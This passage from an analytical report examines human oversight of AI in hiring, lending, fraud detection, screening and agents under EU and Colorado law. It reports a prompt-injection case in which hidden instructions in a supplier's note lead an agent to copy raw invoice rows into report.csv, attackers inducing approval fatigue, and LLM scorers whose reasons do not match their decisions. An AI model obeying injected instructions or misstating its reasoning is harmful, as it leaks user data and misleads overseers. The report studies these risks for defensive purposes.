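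The Attorney General has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and that the state has not defined such violations. The Chamber asked for an estimate of compliance costs and for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The request for more time is reasonable for employers that have never recorded how their recruiters decide, since they can't produce evidence about reviews that nobody documented.

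### One recruiter under three laws

In the accounting example from the section on hiring, a fixed rule rejected 200 applicants without the right degree. Software ranked the other 1,000, and a recruiter read the top 20 applications and invited five people to interview. The table shows how each law would probably treat these groups if the employer were in the EU or Colorado.

| Law | The 20 whose applications the recruiter read | The 980 whose applications nobody opened | The 200 whom the fixed rule rejected |
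|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Covered; the recruiter needs training, support and authority to overrule the ranking | Covered, but nobody has to read their applications | Probably not covered, because people wrote the rule |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered if the recruiter's review is meaningful | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this | Covered, with no individual review to use as evidence | Probably covered |

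To monitor the system properly under the AI Act, the employer needs somebody besides the recruiter to compare selection rates or review a sample of the applications that fell below the cutoff.

Under the GDPR, the recruiter considered no information about the person ranked 400th, which is hard to reconcile with the regulators' demand for a reviewer who looks at all the relevant data. The employer might argue that the recruiter decided about everyone by choosing to stop at 20. SCHUFA also gives the person ranked 400th an argument against the vendor, because the employer drew strongly on the vendor's ranking. But that judgment was about credit scores, so a court would have to extend it to job applicants.

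The contract exception gives the employer a better defence. The European guidelines accept that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist, but this employer has only 1,000. Reading the remaining 980 at three minutes each would take 49 hours, which is expensive for one vacancy but not impossible. Even if the exception applies, anyone the software rejected can ask for human intervention.

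In Colorado, the recruiter's notes could rebut the presumption for the 15 people whose applications were read but who were not invited. Evidence that the recruiter judged each application before seeing its score would help, and one of the August options explicitly mentioned such evidence. That evidence would not help with the other 980 applicants. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gave the example of an employer that used a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and it treated the other 77 as owed a notice. On that reading, this employer owes 980 notices.

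If 5% of those people ask for a human review, someone has to read 49 applications without AI. That takes about two and a half hours at the recruiter's usual speed, or longer for a thorough review. If the people who ask are typical of the 980, about two of them will be among the 38 strong applicants the AI ranked too low. But the notice may arrive 30 days after the decision and the review may take another 45, so the employer may have filled the job by then. An employer that wants these reviews to be able to change who gets hired should send the notices before it makes an offer.

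When rebuttal succeeds, the law no longer treats the tool as having materially influenced the decision. An applicant rejected after a careful review therefore gets no explanation of the tool's role and no right under this law to a second review. This makes sense if the first review was independent, but if it was independent only on paper, the applicant loses the procedure that might have exposed the problem.

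### Can oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make it easier for governments to justify faulty or controversial systems, because a promise of human review reassures the public without fixing the system. Responsibility can also shift from the agency that chose the software to the employee who failed to correct it.

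Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should need democratic approval before it adopts the system.

In 2026 officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also voiced doubts about human oversight. In payments, for example, a bank may promise that analysts review held transfers, but any that expire before an analyst opens them get no human review.

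The experiments with radiologists and the experience in Michigan support the first half of Green's argument, but not its strongest form. Michigan's investigators had a very poor record, but the state still reversed a smaller share of their findings than of the computer's, which is no reason to think removing them would have helped. A person can also do things that don't depend on spotting statistical errors, such as listening to a claimant who has evidence the system never received.

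The second half of the argument is strongest for laws that no longer cover a system once a person is added, such as Article 22 and California's rules. Under these laws, a company has a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer improves nothing. The AI Act gives companies less incentive to do this, because a hiring or credit system remains high-risk even with a reviewer, and the provider must still meet separate requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management.

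Defenders of oversight rules can also reply that regulators can demand proof of oversight. Colorado partly does this by asking for evidence of time, authority and independent review. These conditions make good oversight possible but don't show that it happens. A record of overrides doesn't show it either, since the reviewer in the earlier example who overrode the AI at random would have many. An employer would have much better evidence if it planted known mistakes in its recruiters' queue and recorded how many they caught.

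## Why one review rule fails across tasks and kinds of AI

The simplest oversight rule is that a person approves every output. It is easy to state and audit, though none of the three laws above generally requires it. The table applies this rule to the four uses, to a text generator that drafts letters, and to an agent, which is software that carries out a task through a series of actions in other programs, such as opening files and sending emails.

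| Use | What the person reviews | Time available | Does the right answer become known? | Who can notice an error | Can anyone undo it? | Where a person helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant payments | One payment and its score | In Brazil, up to 30 minutes by day, if the bank holds it | Usually for frauds that pass, rarely for honest payments the bank blocks | The customer | A block, yes; a completed transfer, rarely | Payments of middling risk |
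| Breast screening | One woman's images | Days | For some misses, within about two years | Another radiologist | A false alarm, mostly; a late diagnosis, no | Suspicious images, read independently |
| Hiring | A ranked list | Days or weeks | Almost never for rejected applicants | Someone who compares many applicants | Only until the employer fills the job | Below the cut-off, and in comparing groups |
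| Lending | A score, a price and the reasons | Up to 30 days in the US | Only for approved borrowers | The applicant, if the stated reason is true | Usually | Setting the policy and checking disputed facts |
| Text generator | Every claim in a document, and what it leaves out | Until someone needs the text | For facts, but often not for tone or emphasis | Someone with the source documents | Until someone sends it | Checking claims against sources |
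| Agent | A sequence of actions | Seconds per step, unless it pauses | Sometimes, from the final result | Someone who can see the whole sequence | Depends on the action | Setting permissions, and before irreversible steps |

### How the rule fails in each use

Fraud detection produces too many outputs for people to review each one. Reviewing all 1,000,000 payments in the earlier example would take 100,000 hours at six minutes each. The rule would fail even with unlimited staff. If analysts missed 15% of frauds and refused 3% of honest payments, they would stop 850 frauds, only 50 more than the classifier flags, and refuse about 30,000 honest payments.

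Reviewing only the alerts can also be impossible if the detector is poor. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates the workload for a hypothetical day in which each alert takes 20 minutes to review. A machine-learning model raises about 255 alerts, which would require 12 to 14 analysts. A set of fixed rules raises about 533,000, which would require nearly 30,000.

Breast screening could follow the rule, since radiologists already read every mammogram. But a radiologist who sees the label "normal" and agrees after a glance meets the rule just as fully as one who judged the image first. The rule also uses radiologists' time poorly, since the mammograms labelled normal in the German PRAIM study would take over 40% of the reading time and yield almost no cancers.

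An employer could satisfy a rule that a recruiter must approve the hiring software's output with one click, because the output is a single list of 1,000 scores. Approving each score separately would take 50 hours at three minutes each. Even then, the recruiter could miss a bias that lowered every score in one group by a few points, because each score could still look reasonable on its own.

Lenders have time to follow the rule, but it has people check individual loans, and a mistaken risk estimate usually shows up only across many loans. In the car-loan experiment, human underwriting also earned less than automated underwriting, so more human underwriting might have made decisions worse.

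When a reviewer checks generated text, one approval has to cover many possible errors. If a letter makes 12 factual claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, about 22% of such letters will contain at least one error. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors will still let almost 5% of letters go out with a mistake. This excludes omissions, which are harder to spot because there is no wrong sentence to find.

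With an agent, the rule can fail even when the reviewer judges every step correctly, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful result.

### A score, a text and a sequence of steps

A classifier chooses among a few outputs, so an organisation can count its errors and adjust its decision threshold. A generated letter has no such threshold, and it can fail in different ways. It can have the right facts but the wrong tone, or be perfect except for one invented date.

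Thresholds can still help when an expert can judge a whole answer as acceptable or not. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied systems in which one AI writes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first AI tries again. Their method uses experts' marks on a sample of passing answers to choose the passing score and the maximum number of attempts. Answers that never pass go to a person.

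With errors limited to 5% of released answers, the method automated 2.5% of questions about financial reports at first and 24% once it had more expert marks. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Trusting consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

So deferral can be used for some generated text as well as for classifiers, but with two complications. Raising the passing score does not always lower the error rate, because the system may then reject a correct first answer and release a wrong later one. Cho and Sun also prove that running the AI more often cannot replace the experts' marks. The AI's own records are enough to measure how often answers pass, but not necessarily how often those answers are right.

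With agents, whether an action is acceptable can also depend on the steps before it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows that tool and recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw invoice rows.

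The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When shown the exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Another version contained the same facts as the log but added a sentence about the combined effect, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. With that version, they approved 24.2%.

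The last improvement could be due to chance, so the study mainly supports showing reviewers the history. With the summary, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and participants approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and 7 of 30 with the log.

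At 33 seconds each, 300 approvals would take almost three hours, and few people would read the last one as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue and finds that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending fewer. That finding comes from a model, not a study of people, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Perplexity and Anthropic, which sell agents, call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and that attackers might cause it on purpose. It also cites Anthropic's data suggesting that experienced users in effect move from being in the loop to being on the loop, as they approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

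Software can enforce some limits without fatigue. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that traced where each file came from. It blocked any action that broke the user's instruction or that it could not trace. For one agent, this cut the rate of completed harmful actions from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor can enforce a limit only if someone has stated it in advance.

### One refused loan, three systems

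The lender in the underwriting section refused an applicant because the credit bureau had recorded a card limit of 1,000 instead of 10,000.

If the lender uses only a classifier, the applicant's score falls just below the cut-off, where an underwriter is most likely to see it. The underwriter can ask for a card statement and correct the limit. People who oversee the policy can check how often such data errors occur and what they cost.

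Suppose a language model drafts the refusal letter and writes, "Your debts are too high for your income." That reason is plausible but wrong, because this applicant earned 65 points for debt compared with income, more than the average approved applicant. Moving the classifier's threshold would not fix the sentence. A simple program could catch the error by comparing the letter's reasons with the factors that lost the applicant the most points. It would be better for the lender to insert those factors into the letter automatically and let the language model write only the rest. Neither measure would reveal the wrong card limit, because the letter would accurately explain a mistaken score.

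Finally, suppose an agent handles the whole application. It fetches the credit report, runs the score, asks the applicant for a card statement, saves the statement, drafts the letter and files the refusal. Every step is allowed. The statement shows the limit of 10,000, but the agent received it after running the score and never reran the score. An underwriter who sees only "File decision and send letter?" has no reason to object. The prompt should show that the refusal assumes a limit of 1,000 and that a document in the file shows 10,000.

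Much of the oversight used for the classifier also works for the agent. The agent's final output is an approval or a refusal, so the lender can count wrong decisions, estimate their cost, plant test cases and send borderline applications to a person. Some methods required for agents and text generators would also help elsewhere. Recording where each fact came from and when it arrived, as is necessary with an agent, would help reviewers find wrong inputs to an ordinary scorecard. Checking stated reasons against the file, as is necessary with a text generator, would help when underwriters write their own reasons for an override.

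Evidence that one part of a system works does not show that the others do. Suppose 5% of scores lead to a wrong decision, 3% of letters misstate the reasons, and a relevant document is overlooked in 2% of files. If these errors are independent, nearly 10% of cases contain at least one, and a lender that validates only its classifier is checking for about half of the errors.

### Language models that score applicants and defend the score

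Some hiring tools now use a language model to score each applicant and explain the score. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They built the résumés with known qualifications, so they knew which of two applications was stronger, which employers usually don't know.

Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did. When the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés affected which one they chose. The researchers found little or no bias linked to applicants' names, but the models' decisions often did not match the reasons they gave.

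A recruiter who checks the explanation may not be checking what produced the score, so an employer should audit the score as it would any other classifier's. It can do this by comparing selection rates and reviewing a sample of applicants who scored below the cut-off. It can also repeat the researchers' test by removing a required qualification from a résumé and seeing whether the score falls.

Explanations can also make wrong scores more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned above a certain income. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw a written explanation. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but they were no more accurate. An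 exploratory analysis suggests this was because the explanation increased how often they followed wrong predictions at least as much as it did for correct ones. Extremely persuasive wording did not increase this effect and made people slower, so ordinary, reasonable-sounding explanations may be the bigger concern.

In another experiment, explanations helped. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw the AI's written reasoning, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. When they saw only its answer, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. The results probably differ from those for student predictions because readers can check an LSAT argument against the question, whereas nothing in a student's profile settles whether that student will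 pass. Likewise, a hiring tool's explanation is easier to check if it quotes the résumé line that shows a missing qualification than if it predicts that someone will be "a strong fit".

Reviewers may also become easier to persuade over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human advisers. A recruiter who has read many good explanations from an AI may therefore be poorly prepared to spot a bad one.

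### Agents that investigate fraud alerts

Banks also use AI agents to collect records and write up the case after the classifier raises an alert and before an analyst makes a decision. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says this halves the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The analysts who tried the mule-account system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* also said its written explanations reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts.

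Less effort could mean that the text removed tedious work, or that analysts checked less. The agent also selects which evidence the analyst sees first. Suppose it summarises nine relevant records but omits a tenth, which shows that someone changed the customer's phone number the day before. Every sentence in the summary is true, but an analyst who reads only the summary will approve the wrong conclusion.

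There is little public research on how often this happens. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found only three systems that investigate in several steps. None of the 18 reported the time or cost per decision, or whether the model's probabilities were calibrated. One of the most detailed evaluations covered 500 card-fraud investigations and measured the evidence the agent found and the logic of its conclusions. It did not test the system against attackers, who can plant instructions in the records an agent reads. Banks may know more than they publish, since such details could help criminals.

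A bank could test how the agent's summary affects analysts' decisions by withholding it from a random share of alerts and comparing all the decisions with the results of a later full investigation. It could also plant summaries that omit a decisive record. An analyst who catches false statements but misses omissions needs direct access to the records and time to search them.

### Choosing oversight by sector or risk

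Some frameworks avoid a single rule by assigning a type of oversight to each sector or level of risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) assigns a person "on the loop" to monitor fraud detection and a person "in the loop" to review each case in clinical decision support. The paper rates a system's risk by how much it influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The paper recommends monitoring for low risk, human approval of each output for medium risk, and a person "in command" for high risk, with the AI only giving advice.

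This framework is better than one rule for everything, and the paper rightly says that reviewing every output of every system would be burdensome. But the framework gives conflicting answers for two of the uses examined here. A system that blocks payments by itself has a high influence on the decision, so if a mistake does even moderate harm, the risk table rates the system medium-high. That rating calls for human approval of every output, but for fraud detection the paper recommends monitoring. The paper also says that credit approval typically needs a person in the loop, but its loan example puts a person in command.

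A more basic problem is that a person cannot always reduce a high risk. The risk table does not include the number of cases or the time available, although the authors acknowledge that review can cause delays in emergencies. For self-driving cars, they recommend that a person confirm manoeuvres such as collision avoidance, or have strict authority over them. At 108 km/h, a car travels 45 metres in the 1.5 seconds that a quick confirmation might take.

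Risk levels apply to a whole system, but the need for review can vary within it. In the chest X-ray research by Gao and colleagues, the need for review differed between the two diagnoses.

Frameworks for agents often sort individual actions instead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, based on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. This gate would let the loan agent save a draft freely but make it pause before sending a refusal. The gate would still have to check the whole sequence of actions, because sending report.csv to an approved auditor could pass as low-risk on its own.

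### What a common template can cover

The best argument for a common template is that it reveals gaps in responsibility before something goes wrong. A bank may use AI to check payments, score borrowers and rank job applicants. If each team describes its oversight differently, an auditor will struggle to tell whether anyone is responsible for tasks such as comparing refusal rates between groups, whereas a common template would show an unassigned task as a blank field.

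Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose such a form in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. It separates oversight of live decisions, of the system's performance over time, and of legal compliance, and records who does each job, what they see and how they can intervene. They tried it on hiring, medical diagnosis, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people shared responsibility in a way that could have let each rely on the other. The trial showed that people could use the form in very different fields, but did not measure whether they then caught more errors. Gaube and colleagues say that the details must vary, and that live oversight of systems with many interacting agents may not be feasible.

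*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Both practices suit classifiers as well as agents, so review rules for different tasks and kinds of AI could also share them.

| Part of the template | The same everywhere | Different for each use |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | A named person for live decisions, for overall results and for legal duties | The expertise each person needs |
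| Workload | A limit per reviewer, and a plan for when the queue exceeds it | The limit, and which cases to drop first |
| Tests | Planted errors and random audits | What counts as an error, and how many cases to test |
| Records | What the reviewer saw, when, and what they decided | For text, the sources of each claim; for an agent, the full sequence of actions |
| Deadlines | A stated outcome if nobody acts in time | The outcome itself |

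The last row is easy to leave out because people writing a form about human review tend to assume that the review will happen. If it doesn't, a held payment in Brazil goes through, a benefit should normally continue, and an agent about to send a refusal letter can wait.
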